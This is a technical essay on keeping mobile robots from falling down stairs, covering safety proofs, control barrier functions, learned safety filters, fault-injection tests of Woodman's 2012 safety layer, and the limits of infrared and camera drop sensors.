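The proof assumes that the sensor makes no mistakes within its range, that the vehicle knows its own state exactly, that nothing in the surroundings moves, and that the area around the starting point is free. Bajcsy and colleagues leave sensor errors and moving surroundings to future work. For drops, "free" has to mean confirmed floor, because an open stairwell is also free of obstacles. The map of known free space only grows, so a hatch opened after the robot has looked at it would remain part of the safe area.

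The researchers also tested the method on a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, with a planner that had learned to navigate from camera images. The robot hit a chair without the safety controller and reached its goal with it. To avoid errors and delays in mapping, the researchers had mapped the room beforehand and revealed only the part of the map within the camera's view. The trial shows that the controller can override a bad planner on a real robot, but not that it would work if sensor readings were wrong.

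### Control barrier functions

The work of calculating *V* grows exponentially with the number of variables in the robot's state. A control barrier function is a formula *h*(*x*) that the designer can write down instead, with *h* ≥ 0 for the safe states. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard definition. In every safe state, the robot must have some control input *u* for which

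*ḣ*(*x*, *u*) > −*α*(*h*(*x*)).

Here *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. The condition lets *h* fall quickly far from the border of the safe set, only slowly near it, and not at all at the border. Any sufficiently smooth controller that meets this condition keeps the robot in the safe set if it starts there.

The simplest case is a robot that reaches any commanded speed instantly. If *h* is the distance *d* to the border and *α*(*h*) = *kh*, the limit becomes *v* ≤ *kd*. With *k* = 1 per second, the robot may drive at up to 0.8 m/s when it is 0.8 m from the border and up to 0.4 m/s when it is 0.4 m away. A safety filter enforces the limit by changing the planner's command as little as possible. At 0.4 m from the border, it reduces a command of 1 m/s to 0.4 m/s and leaves a command of 0.3 m/s unchanged.

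If *k* is too large, the guarantee does not hold for a real machine. With *k* = 2.5, the delivery robot may travel at 1 m/s when it is 0.4 m from the border, but it needs 0.5 m to brake from that speed. Dean and colleagues' definition allows this because it puts no limit on the control input. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) restricts its definition to inputs the machine can produce, which a designer needs for a robot with ordinary brakes.

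A barrier can also be needlessly strict. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that a valid barrier can certify at most all the states from which the robot can remain safe, and that a larger certified set can restrict the robot less. With *k* = 1, the delivery robot may travel at only 0.8 m/s when it is 0.8 m from the border, although its brakes would allow about 1.26 m/s if its software reacted instantly.

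### Errors measured in metres

All these proofs can allow for a sensor error, as long as the designer knows its largest possible size. Suppose the delivery robot measures 0.8 m of confirmed floor but may be wrong by up to 0.1 m. It can then rely on only 0.7 m, and its greatest safe speed is the solution of

0.3*v* + *v*²/2 = 0.7,

which is −0.3 + √1.49, or about 0.92 m/s instead of 1 m/s.

Mitsch and colleagues proved this kind of correction separately for three sources of error. They add the largest position error to the required distance, multiply the braking deceleration by the smallest share of it that the robot can count on, and add the largest speed error to the measured speed. The last two rows of this table combine these corrections for a delivery robot that is not accelerating.

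| Possible errors | Greatest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s |
| Range wrong by up to 0.1 m | 0.92 m/s |
| The same, and braking as low as half its normal value | 0.70 m/s |
| Both of these, and true speed up to 0.05 m/s above the reading | 0.65 m/s on the speedometer |

The cost of an inaccurate sensor is therefore small here, and the cost of a wet floor is much larger.

Dean and colleagues made a similar correction to barrier functions. The controller knows only an estimate *x̂* of the state, which may be wrong by up to *ε*. They require

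*ḣ*(*x̂*, *u*) − *ε*(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + *L*₃‖*u*‖) > −*α*(*h*(*x̂*)),

where the three constants *L* measure how steeply the terms of the original condition change from one state to the next, and ‖*u*‖ is the size of the control input. For the simple robot above, this reduces to *v* ≤ *k*(*d̂* − *ε*), where *d̂* is the measured distance. At a measured 0.8 m with a possible error of 0.1 m and *k* = 1, the limit is 0.7 m/s. The third constant matters for more complicated machines, in which a strong command based on a wrong estimate can itself cause the accident.

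The harder task is to find *ε* when a neural network or another learned program produces the estimate. Researchers in machine learning usually report the average error, whereas the proof needs an upper limit at every state. Dean and colleagues leave this problem open and assume a simplified limit,

error ≤ *Lγ* + *σ*/√*N*,

where *N* is the number of training examples within a distance *γ* of the robot's state, *L* reflects how quickly the correct answer changes from place to place, and *σ* reflects the noise in the training data. Halving the second term takes four times as many examples. If there are no examples nearby, *N* is zero and the formula gives no limit at all.

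They tested the method only on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled machine that has to balance. A program trained on 800 images estimated the machine's position and tilt from a virtual camera. The machine left its safe set with the ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the robust filter, which allowed for an error of 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above the theorem's limit. The researchers also estimated the constants *L* from a grid of sample states, which could miss a steeper change between grid points. Because of these two small gaps, the theorem does not strictly cover this run.

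### An error that has no size in metres

Suppose the software misreads an open stairwell as floor, so the robot measures 5 m of confirmed floor when it has only 0.8 m. Covering this error with a margin would take 4.2 m. A longer stairwell would need a longer margin, up to the sensor's whole range in the worst case. Subtracting that from any measured distance would leave nothing, so the robot could never move.

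A larger margin would not prevent this fall, because the software has classified the opening as floor. It may still have measured the distance to the top step to the nearest millimetre. Every step of the induction also remains valid, and the robot stays within the area marked as confirmed floor, but it falls because part of that area is the opening.

Dean and colleagues assume that two different states never produce the same measurement. This assumption fails when a void and a black floor leave the same gap in a laser scan. No program, however well trained, can tell the two apart from identical data.

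### Whether the proofs only move the difficulty

A sceptic can object that such proofs achieve little, because they replace the question of whether the robot will fall into a stairwell with nearly the same question, whether its software will ever misclassify a stairwell as floor. Mitsch and colleagues concede part of this. They claim that collisions can never occur "as long as the robot fits to the model", but accept that verification cannot show whether the model is realistic.

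A proof shows the designer exactly what to test. Without one, a tester could try ten speeds, ten distances and ten kinds of floor, which makes 1,000 combinations, and the robot might still fail at an eleventh speed. With the proof, the tester can measure the braking on each floor, the longest delay between decisions and the largest range error, and the theorem then covers every combination of speed and distance. Designers can also use the proofs to derive monitors, which check that the running robot still behaves like the model. If the robot commands 1 m/s² of braking but achieves 0.6 m/s², a monitor can detect the difference and software can lower the speed limit.

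This reply is convincing for brakes and timing, which engineers can measure with ordinary instruments. It is weaker for sensor interpretation, because a tester would need examples of everything that might look like floor, and nobody has a complete list. A monitor that uses the same sensors would misread the same things as floor. Tests can estimate the rate of misreadings, with statistical guarantees under further assumptions, but a theorem that the robot never falls requires that rate to be zero.

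### A safe robot that never arrives

A robot that never moves satisfies every safety condition in this section, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove some results about progress. They show that a robot on a clear, straight lane can reach a waypoint and stop there if it approaches slowly enough for the size of the target area. At 0.64 m/s, the delivery robot would need a target area a little over 0.4 m long. They also show that a robot can cross an intersection, but only if the other vehicle keeps moving, since an obstacle that stopped there permanently would block the way.

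In an unknown building, the corresponding assumption is that some route runs entirely over floor the robot can confirm is there. No proof can establish this, because the building may have no such route. If a black mat that returns no laser signal stretches across the only corridor, a robot that treats unseen space as forbidden will wait in front of it indefinitely. A person could tell the robot that the mat is safe, but the guarantee would then also depend on that person's judgement.

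The robot may even be unable to start. When somebody switches it on, it has no earlier observations of the blind strip of floor just in front of it, so the rule forbids it to move forward. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the area around the start is known to be free, within a radius of 1.5 m in their main example. In practice, whoever switches the robot on would have to check that area.

Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledge that their safe set can be very restrictive early on, when the robot has seen little. Their safety controller also intervened more often with a camera than with a laser scanner that saw in all directions, because the camera left more space unseen. The restriction helped in one simulation, where a door blocked most of the camera's view and the planner alone drove the robot into it. With the safety controller, the robot turned on the spot until it had seen enough, then went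 through the doorway. Looking from another angle takes little time and doesn't require weakening any assumption, so a designer should have the robot try it before asking for help.

### Learned controllers and learned filters

*CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) tries to build the safety condition into the controller itself. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error to earn more reward. During training in simulation, a barrier filter corrected unsafe commands, and the network lost reward whenever it needed correcting. The researchers then removed the filter to run the network on a real humanoid, where noisy estimates of the robot's state make filters hard to run.

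Their theorem concerns a much simpler machine, a point that moves exactly as commanded in short time steps. If its commands satisfy the barrier condition, *h* can fall below zero only by a small amount, which shrinks towards zero as the steps get shorter. The researchers do not prove that the trained network's commands satisfy the condition. Their evidence for this is experimental and includes 1,000 random simulated courses in which a point-like robot had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or wall.

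| Safety measures in training | Success with the filter running | Success without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

Removing the filter from the best controller raised the number of failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. When the filter was removed from a controller trained with it as the only safety measure, that controller did worse than one trained with no safety measures, probably because it had come to rely on the filter's corrections. These results are a reason to keep the filter on a robot near a stairwell.

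Without a filter, the humanoid, a Unitree G1, avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with risers up to 0.3 m high. The barrier for stairs was meant to keep the robot from catching its toe on the next riser, and the robot climbed by feel, with no sensor pointed at the steps. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether it would notice an unexpected drop.

Another line of work replaces the reachability calculation with a learned one. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a world model, a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers called a latent state. The model also predicts how the robot's actions will change that state. A separate learned classifier labels each latent state as a failure or not. This suits failures that are hard to describe in equations, such as spilling a drink. It could also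 spare a designer from defining a drop by its depth and width.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) gives the equation for the value of a latent state *z*:

*V*(*z*) = min{*l*(*z*), max *V*(*z*′)}.

Here *l* is the learned measure of how far *z* is from failure, *z*′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over the robot's possible actions. A negative *V* means the robot will fail whatever it does. The equation means the same in Bajcsy and colleagues' work, but there *l* is a distance, equations describe the robot's motion, and a numerical method with known properties calculates *V*. In a latent filter, all three come from training. The latent state in one of the 2025 experiments had 544 numbers, far too many for an exact solution, so the researchers approximated *V*. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a common approximation that also gives a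 failure many steps ahead less weight than an immediate one.

No theorem guarantees that such a filter will keep a real robot safe. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that training and using the filter both depend on futures that the world model generates. A model trained only in rooms with complete floors might predict that the floor continues across a stairwell, and the filter would then assign a high value to driving on.

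*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user supply an image during operation to specify what the robot should avoid. A building manager could give the robot a photograph of an open stairwell, and the filter would treat sufficiently similar latent states as failures. *AnySafe* calibrates the threshold for "sufficiently similar", but in terms of similarity rather than distance, so a designer cannot convert it into metres and compare it with the 0.8 m the robot needs to stop. The filter may also miss a floor hatch that does not resemble the photograph.

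## What fault-injection experiments show about programmed safe behaviours

A proof of safe motion assumes that the robot's software obeys its safety rule and that its sensors work. Engineers use fault injection to test what happens when either assumption is false, for example by sending a wrong command or disabling a sensor. Woodman and colleagues, whose checklist led them to write a policy about sudden drops, published such tests in 2012. They described their software in enough detail for readers to check its rules and formulas as well as the results.

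### A separate safety layer

If one program handles both a robot's task and its safety, a programmer who changes how the robot fetches a parcel can accidentally disable the check that keeps it off the stairs. The subsumption architecture, developed by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, divides the software into separate layers of simple behaviours that combine into complex ones. One layer can suppress the output of another, and programmers can add or remove a behaviour while the rest of the robot keeps working.

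Woodman and colleagues used this idea in their Safety Protection System. This safety layer sits between the controllers, which carry out the task, and the actuators (the motors that move the robot). Only a controller can start a movement, but the safety layer can slow or block it.

1. Sensors produce raw readings.
2. Sensor functions turn the readings into a value and a confidence level, such as 300 mm to the nearest object with a confidence of 0.9.
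3. Safety policies compare the value and the confidence with fixed limits.
4. If the comparison fails, the system suppresses the actuators that the policy covers, whatever the controller requests.

When a policy blocks a controller, the software checks which policy is active and chooses another controller, such as one that drives around an obstruction. The controllers rely on this information so heavily that the robot cannot work with the safety layer switched off, so the researchers could not test an unprotected robot for comparison.

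### Rules that permit and rules that restrict

In its general form, a policy reads as follows:

```
IF    the robot is in the required state
AND   the safety state is the required one
AND   the sensor value lies within acceptable limits
AND   its confidence is at least the required level
THEN  permit the actuators
ELSE  restrict them
```

The safety state is a memory that the policies share. After one policy detects a person, for example, the others can treat that person as present until a timer runs out, even if the sensors no longer detect them.

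A designer can also write a policy that restricts the actuators when its conditions are true. Woodman's team calculates the required confidence for both types of policy from the hazard analysis. If *s* is the weight for severity and *R* is the greatest of the risks to people, movable objects and fixed objects, a permitting policy requires a confidence of *sR* and a restricting policy requires 1 − *sR*. A permitting policy must require a confidence of at least 0.5. If the formula gives 1, the designers have to remove the hazard in some other way.

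In the worked example, a robot must slow down when it carries an object near a person. A direct risk to one person has a weight of 0.5 and medium severity a weight of 1.5, so *sR* = 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The robot may move at normal speed if it is at least 0.75 confident that nobody is there, and must slow down if it is at least 0.25 confident that somebody is.

If these confidence levels were true probabilities, the two rules would be the same test, because a 75% chance that nobody is there leaves a 25% chance that somebody is. They differ when the sensor fails, because the software then returns a confidence of −999, which is below both thresholds. The permitting rule then restricts the robot, but under the restricting rule it continues at normal speed unless another policy intervenes.

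Of the two rules for drops described at the start, "stop when a drop is detected" is a restricting rule and "move only onto confirmed floor" is a permitting one. A designer who wants a dead sensor to stop the robot should use a permitting rule.

### The 22 policies and the meaning of "drop"

Woodman and colleagues rank the part-sorting robot's 22 policies by how severely they restrict it.

| Response | Conditions |
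|---|---|
| Abort all actuators | Fire; crash; maintenance mode |
| Stop all actuators | Sudden drop; spoken "stop"; collision; unscheduled weight change; unintended movement |
| Stop some actuators | Object out of reach; obstruction imminent; at the table; taking an object from a person; picking up an object; depositing an object; axes orientation; wet floor; too much gripper pressure |
| Slow three actuators | Approaching the table; person detected; obstruction near; carrying an object; approaching an object |

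The article does not define "drop" or give a depth, sensor or confidence level for "Sudden drop detected". The checklist mentions floors of varying height that may make a robot unstable, which suggests a drop in the floor ahead. But "sudden" fits an event better than a staircase, and the policies on weight change and unintended movement monitor changes to the robot itself, so the phrase could also mean that the robot has begun to fall. The policy can prevent an accident if it responds to a drop ahead, but it can only limit the damage if the robot is already falling.

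The response also fits poorly with the system's principle of treating forward and reverse drive as separate actuators, so that a policy can block movement towards danger but still let the robot move away. The "Sudden drop detected" policy stops both. This is sensible if a wheel is already over the edge, because reversing could tip the robot further. But if the robot has only detected stairs ahead, the policy leaves it at the top of them, although the earlier requirement for the delivery robot was to withdraw at least 1 m.

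*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* describes a newer, stricter monitor that checks conditions before and after each action. After any violation, it halts the robot and rejects every later action. This prevents a faulty planner from overriding the halt, but it also means the robot can't back away from the stairs, even if the planner is sound.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists what designers should specify for each condition that a monitor checks. Applied to the delivery robot, with illustrative figures, the list gives a fuller policy:

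| Item | Policy for drops |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The floor is confirmed for the whole stopping distance |
| Signal and update rate | Floor height ahead, ten times a second |
| Threshold | A fall of more than 3 cm within 10 cm, or no reading |
| Response and deadline | Block forward drive within 0.3 s; permit reverse if the floor behind is clear |
| Authority to resolve it | The building's staff, if the robot finds no other route |

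### How the software calculates confidence

A sensor function takes several readings, reports their median and calculates a confidence level from their scatter. The number of readings is

*n* = 2(*r*/*q*),

where *r* is the confidence that the policy requires and *q* is a fixed score for the sensor function's reliability. The confidence is then

*c* = 2*r* − *σ*/*n*,

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the readings. These formulas have several faults that a few lines of arithmetic reveal.

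The first problem is that the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a policy requires *r* = 0.7 and the sensor function's score is *q* = 0.35, so the robot takes four readings. They are 900, 910, 890 and 900 mm, with a standard deviation of about 8.16 mm. The confidence is 1.4 − 8.16/4 = −0.64, and the policy stops the robot. In metres, the standard deviation is 0.00816 and the confidence is just under 1.4, so the policy lets the robot drive on. The rule is therefore unsafe unless the designer fixes the unit and chooses weights to suit it.

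The confidence of 1.4 is itself a problem, because Woodman and colleagues define confidence as a value from 0 to 1. Perfectly steady readings score above 1 whenever *r* exceeds 0.5. When *r* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.5, the sensor function takes only one reading, so calculating the standard deviation requires dividing by *n* − 1, which is zero.

The formulas also accept a larger standard deviation where the risk is higher, when they should accept a smaller one. The confidence reaches the required level when *σ* is no more than *rn*, or 2*r*²/*q*. With *q* = 0.25 and readings in millimetres, a permitting policy that requires a confidence of 0.5 accepts a standard deviation of up to 2 mm, and one that requires 0.75 accepts up to 4.5 mm.

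Movement can also look like a fault. If the robot approaches a wall at 0.15 m/s and takes four readings 50 ms apart, each is 7.5 mm shorter than the last. Their standard deviation is 9.7 mm, which gives a confidence of about −1 when *r* = 0.7, so the robot would stop.

The most serious fault is that scatter measures whether readings agree with each other, not whether they are correct. A sensor that returns the same wrong distance every time has a standard deviation of zero, so it is given the highest possible confidence. Woodman's team chose a simple calculation because it was easier to diagnose, and expected to need a more comprehensive one later.

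### The 2012 experiments

The researchers tested the system on a simulated PeopleBot, a wheeled robot. In the first experiment, they injected a command to drive forward during the sorting task, 72 seconds after the start. The robot was at the table, so the "At table" policy was blocking forward drive. The system rejected the command, which would otherwise have driven the robot into the table.

Woodman and colleagues acknowledge that this was to be expected because the policy always activates when the robot detects a table. The test shows that the connection between policy and actuator works and that a controller can make a mistake without causing a collision. It involved one command and one policy, and the robot had already detected the hazard.

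The second experiment used an ultrasonic sensor, which uses sound to measure the distance to the nearest object. The researchers injected two faulty readings 50 ms apart, and the confidence fell below the required 0.7. They then simulated a complete failure, in which the sensor returned an error value and the software set the confidence to −999. They report that the drop in confidence triggered the policy in both cases.

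They also timed the slowest policy, which detects people. Over 20 trials, it took an average of 218 ms to restrict the actuators after a person stood in front of the robot. At its top speed of 0.15 m/s, the robot travels 32.7 mm in that time.

At 1 m/s, the delivery robot would travel 0.22 m in 218 ms, which is within the 0.3 s allowed for its reaction. But 218 ms is an average, and a guarantee requires the longest delay. The researchers give only an upper limit of 0.5 s for the delay that the safety layer adds. If the robot took 0.5 s to react, it would need 1 m to stop, but stairs come into its view at 0.8 m.

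None of these fault tests involved a drop. Woodman's doctoral thesis, *Novel approaches for the safety of human-robot interaction* (2013), reports later experiments on physical hardware as well as in simulation. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) does include a test at real stairs, in which a cleaning robot for a pedestrian underpass detected the edge with its laser scanner and stopped. The scanner was working normally, so the test doesn't show what the robot would do if the scanner failed. The team ran only functional tests and did not calculate how reliable the safety functions were.

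### Faults that the confidence level would miss

Newer test tools offer a wider choice of faults. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting for an Autonomous Racing Stack* (2025) describes one that can delay a signal, multiply it, shift it by a constant, repeat it or add random noise. The tool in *Failing Gracefully* (2026) distinguishes faults that appear suddenly from those that develop gradually, such as a growing sensor error.

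The next table applies some of these to the 2012 formula. An obstacle is 150 mm away, the robot must stop for anything closer than 200 mm, and the required confidence is 0.7.

| Fault | Four readings (mm) | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150, 151, 149, 150 | 1.2 | Stops |
| One wild reading | 150, 151, 149, 900 | −92 | Stops |
| No output | Error value | −999 | Stops |
| Constant error of 100 mm | 250, 251, 249, 250 | 1.2 | Drives on |
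| Stuck at an old value | 900, 900, 900, 900 | 1.4 | Drives on |

The formula detects both kinds of fault that Woodman's team injected. It does not detect a constant error, and it gives the stuck sensor a higher score than the healthy one. It would also fail to detect gradual drift, because the readings span only a fraction of a second.

The remedy is to check the sensor's readings against an independent measurement. If the wheels have turned far enough to move the robot 0.5 m towards a wall but the measured distance hasn't changed, either the sensor is stuck or the wheels are slipping. The robot should stop in both cases.

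### An error in a single rule

The printed policy for the ultrasonic test stops forward drive if the obstacle is less than 200 mm away and the confidence is at least 0.7, but the accompanying text describes stopping the robot if the obstacle is less than 200 mm away *or* the confidence falls below 0.7.

| Measured distance | Confidence | Printed rule | Rule in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mm | 0.9 | Stop | Stop |
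| 150 mm | 0.3 | Drive on | Stop |
| 900 mm | 0.9 | Drive on | Drive on |
| 900 mm | 0.3 | Drive on | Stop |

Under the printed rule, a robot with an unreliable sensor keeps driving even when that sensor reports an obstacle 150 mm away. The complete sensor failure would not have stopped it either, because the error value of −1 is below 200 but the confidence of −999 is below the required 0.7. Woodman and colleagues report that the faults triggered the policy, so their software probably followed the text and the mistake is in the printed rule.

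A correct rule would permit forward drive if the distance is at least 200 mm and the confidence is at least 0.7, and otherwise stop the robot. The printed rule applies the confidence threshold of a permitting rule to a restricting one. A programmer who copied it would build a less cautious robot than the designers intended. The error is easy to miss because requiring high confidence sounds cautious. Testing with a normal sensor would not reveal it, because the two versions agree whenever confidence is high. Injecting a low confidence value would reveal it immediately, which is a good argument for fault injection.

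### Conflicts between rules

Two of the 22 policies may contradict each other. For example, one could stop the wheels when the robot detects a person while another lets the wheels turn. Woodman's team was developing a tool to compare all 231 pairs of policies. While the robot is running, the system also checks each new restriction against those already in force. If two restrictions contradict each other, the robot stops. If one requires slowing and the other stopping, the more severe restriction applies.

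The tool could not yet examine policies in groups of three or more, and there are 1,540 possible groups of three alone. On a narrow landing, for example, one policy might block forward drive because of the stairs, a second might block reverse because of a person, and a third might block turning because of a wall. Only all three together would trap the robot. It would be safe where it stood, but it would block the landing until the person moved.

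### When the monitor and the robot share a sensor

A run-time monitor, or shield, checks a robot while it operates and intervenes when a condition fails. It adds little protection against common-cause failures, in which the same fault disables both the monitor and the software it checks. Woodman and colleagues give the example of a speed sensor that reads too low. The controller accelerates to compensate, and the safety layer, which uses the same sensor, does not detect that the robot is going too fast.

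They recommend duplicate sensors but had not yet decided whether to use the reading with the higher confidence or an average weighted by confidence. Suppose one floor sensor is stuck at floor level while the other measures a stair 175 mm down, with readings that vary by 2 mm either way. With the same settings as before, the stuck sensor has a confidence of 1.4 and the working one 0.99. If the system uses the reading with the higher confidence, the robot drives on. The weighted average gives a depth of about 70 mm, which still counts as a drop.

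Safeguards can share more than sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) includes clocks among the shared parts that can defeat several safeguards at once. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that a shared fault can invalidate both the decision to permit a movement and the fallback if that movement goes wrong. For example, a corrupted map could hide the stairwell ahead of the delivery robot and a second one behind it, and the robot would then withdraw into the second.

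In *Safe-ROS* (2025), researchers gave a nuclear inspection robot an independent safety system whose one requirement was to stop the robot when it was too close to an obstacle. The design permits separate hardware and sensors, but in their implementation the safety system and the controller ran on the same hardware and shared some software packages, so a computer crash could stop both. The researchers had not yet carried out physical trials.

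An unplanned fault in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) shows the benefit of keeping a shield's sensing separate from the task software's. The task software used an external tracking system to find the robot's position, while the shield used only a laser scanner on the robot. When the tracker gave a wrong position, the robot still avoided obstacles. It had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield and collided in 27.8% of runs without it. The success rate was 61.1% either way, so the shield did not reduce the robot's availability by that measure. With only 18 runs, however, the true collision rate with the shield could be as high as about 15%, at 95% confidence. The fault was also in the one sensor that the shield didn't use, so the incident doesn't show how the shield would perform with a faulty laser scanner.

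Two monitors can fail together even when they use different signals. *Dual Stress* (2026) simulated 2,000 navigation scenarios, without injecting faults, and recorded 309 collisions in which braking could still have helped. An alarm based on "stress" in the motion planner gave warning in time in 213 cases and missed 96, while a set of distance-based detectors gave warning in time in 146 and missed 163. If the misses were independent, both would have missed about 96 × 163 / 309 = 51 collisions. Both actually missed 78, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the double failures by about a third. The distance detectors were still worth having, since they caught 18 collisions that the planner alarm missed.

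### Injecting faults into newer safety layers

In some recent experiments, as with the forward command at 72 seconds, the task software makes a mistake and the safety layer has to correct it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) imitates a missed detection by recording a simulated car's actions on an empty road and replaying them on a road with an obstacle. A tester could do the same with the delivery robot by recording its commands as it crosses an intact landing and replaying them at an open stairwell. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injects faulty high-level commands close to the borders of restricted zones, where a wrong command does most harm. Both methods test whether the safety layer can overrule a mistaken controller, but the safety layer still receives correct data.

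*Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) tests several safety filters in simulation by adding random noise to the distances they receive or delaying their obstacle updates, while leaving the simulated world unchanged. Under low and medium noise, one filter, PFM, spent many more time steps in collision, while a barrier-function filter stayed relatively stable. Under delay, the filters' collision counts were closer together and PFM's was the lowest, so a designer who tested only noise would reject the filter that performed best under delay.

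Brief faults can cause collisions. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports experiments that hid the vehicle ahead from a car's perception for more than 0.4 s at a time. Collisions followed in 27.3% of highway runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and began braking 0.6 s late on average. The same delay would add 0.6 m to the delivery robot's stopping distance at 1 m/s, bringing it to 1.4 m.

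A shared memory like the 2012 safety state would help here, because the controller could keep acting on an obstacle that it had briefly stopped detecting. It makes sense for the memory of a person to expire on a timer, since the person may have walked away. A stairwell does not move, so the robot should remember its edge until it has positively confirmed floor there.

### What a count of survived faults means

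A robot can pass a fault-injection test without ever meeting the hazard. *EAST* (Tian et al., 2026) reports 1,600 simulated runs of AI-controlled robots with injected faults. In 699 runs (43.69%) the robot violated a safety requirement. In another 531 it met the intended hazard without a violation, and in the remaining 370 it neither violated a requirement nor met the hazard. A tester who counted every run without a violation as a success would report 901 successes, but 41% of those runs did not test the robot's response to the hazard. At a stairwell, the equivalent would be a robot that loses its floor sensor but happens to turn away from the stairs.

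Tian et al. also ran controls in which the test software was active but injected no faults, and it reported no false violations. These controls matter because a fault injector that disturbs the robot's timing could cause the failures it records.

The 43.69% depends on which faults the testers chose and how often they injected them, so it is not the chance that a robot will have an accident. To estimate that risk, an engineer has to multiply the rate at which each fault occurs in service by the share of its injections that lead to harm, and add the results. For example, if a stuck floor sensor occurs once in 10,000 hours and causes a fall in 5% of injections, it contributes 0.5 falls per 100,000 hours. If a late reading occurs once in 100 hours and causes a fall in 0.1% of injections, it contributes one fall over the same period, so it is the greater danger even though it is fifty times less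 likely to cause a fall when injected.

This sum leaves out faults that nobody thought to inject, so it can only underestimate the risk. Fault injection therefore has the same weakness as hazard analysis. It can show how a robot responds to the faults on a list, and sometimes that a rule is wrong, but not that the list is complete.

Mistakes made with high confidence are particularly difficult for safety monitoring. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) covers robots that people control through signals from the brain and muscles. Its safety monitoring failed in 5.8% of cases, and high-confidence misclassification was the most common cause, accounting for 42% of those failures. A tester can easily inject a similar mistake at a stairwell by making the software report floor with a confidence of 0.95. Unless the safety layer has another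 source of information, the robot will predictably drive over the edge. The test cannot show how often the software would make that mistake on its own.

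## What perception tests show about misread sensors

Testers point a robot's sensors at real floors and drops, without injecting any faults, and count how often the software mistakes one for the other. A miss is a drop reported as floor, which can cause a fall. A false alarm is floor reported as a drop, which causes a needless stop.

### Noise, deceptive surfaces and unfamiliar scenes

Noise makes a sensor's readings of the same floor vary slightly at random, while a deceptive surface produces the same wrong reading every time. Black carpet absorbs a sensor's light, glass lets it through, still water reflects it like a mirror, and tall grass returns it from well above the ground. Software can also misclassify accurate readings if the scene is unlike anything in its training data.

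| Source of error | Example | Effect of measuring again from the same place |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Readings of a flat floor vary by about 1 cm | The average moves closer to the true height |
| Deceptive surface | Black carpet returns no light | The same error recurs |
| Unfamiliar scene | The training images contained no metal gratings | The same error usually recurs |

Averaging *n* independent readings divides their standard deviation by √*n*. Suppose the delivery robot's floor readings have a standard deviation of 1 cm, and it stops when a reading is more than 2 cm below floor level. It will stop needlessly on 2.3% of its readings of flat floor and miss 2.3% of steps that are 4 cm deep. If it averages four readings, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 cm and both error rates fall to about 0.003%.

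If a deceptive surface makes every reading 3 cm too high, the 4 cm step appears to be 1 cm deep. The robot then misses it in 84% of single readings and 98% of averages of four. Averaging makes the result worse here because it reduces the scatter that occasionally produced a correct answer.

Looking from another position is more useful than waiting, because a different angle may change how a surface reflects light or how a scene appears to the software.

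### Infrared cliff sensors on dark and shiny floors

The drop sensors on most household cleaning robots sit on the underside. An infrared lamp lights the floor and a detector measures the reflected light. The patent *Robot obstacle detection system* describes a version where the lamp's beam and the detector's field of view cross in a small region where the floor should be. If the floor is below this region, the light lands outside the detector's view. The lamp's light also varies at a set frequency, and the detector is tuned to that frequency to help separate the lamp's light from other light in the room.

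A robot follows the confirmed-floor rule if it stops whenever no light returns. It stops at a stairwell or if its lamp fails. The drawback is that it also stops at a black floor, which returns too little light.

Manufacturers acknowledge this. eufy's *Why Is RoboVac Not Suitable for Black Flooring or Carpet?* applies to 20 models. Tapo tells owners that its cliff sensor does not work on black floors and answers a question about how to prevent falls there, so some robots may miss a drop. Neither company gives an error rate.

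The Robotics Club logged an informal bench test of an infrared cliff sensor on several surfaces. The sensor worked on white tile. On black tile it gave many false alarms when tilted, but worked when pointed straight at the surface. A black chair gave the same results. One member suggested that a smooth surface scatters too little light back to a tilted sensor. If so, polish matters as well as colour.

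The log records no counts, so it gives no error rate, but it does show why repeating the reading doesn't correct the error. The sensor took 390 readings a second, or about 117 in the 0.3 s that the delivery robot needs to react. On black tile, all 117 would come from the same surface at the same angle. Changing the angle solved the problem, although a sensor pointing straight down gives less warning than one tilted forwards.

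False alarms can also lead people to disable the sensor. Anker's *Do eufy RoboVacs Work on Dark Floors?* suggests that owners with no stairs or other drops at home cover the drop sensors with light-coloured opaque tape. The tape reflects the sensor's light, so the robot detects floor everywhere. If the owner later moves to a house with stairs and forgets the tape, the robot will miss every drop. A designer who accepts frequent false alarms for safety has to consider what users will do about them.

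### Detecting drops with cameras

Faster robots need to recognise drops from further away than a cliff sensor can. One method is stereo vision, in which software finds the same point in images from two cameras and calculates its distance from the difference in its position between the two images. *Detecting Obstacles and Drop-offs using Stereo and Motion Cues* (Murarka, Sridharan and Kuipers, 2008) deals with kerbs and downward stairs because researchers had paid them little attention.

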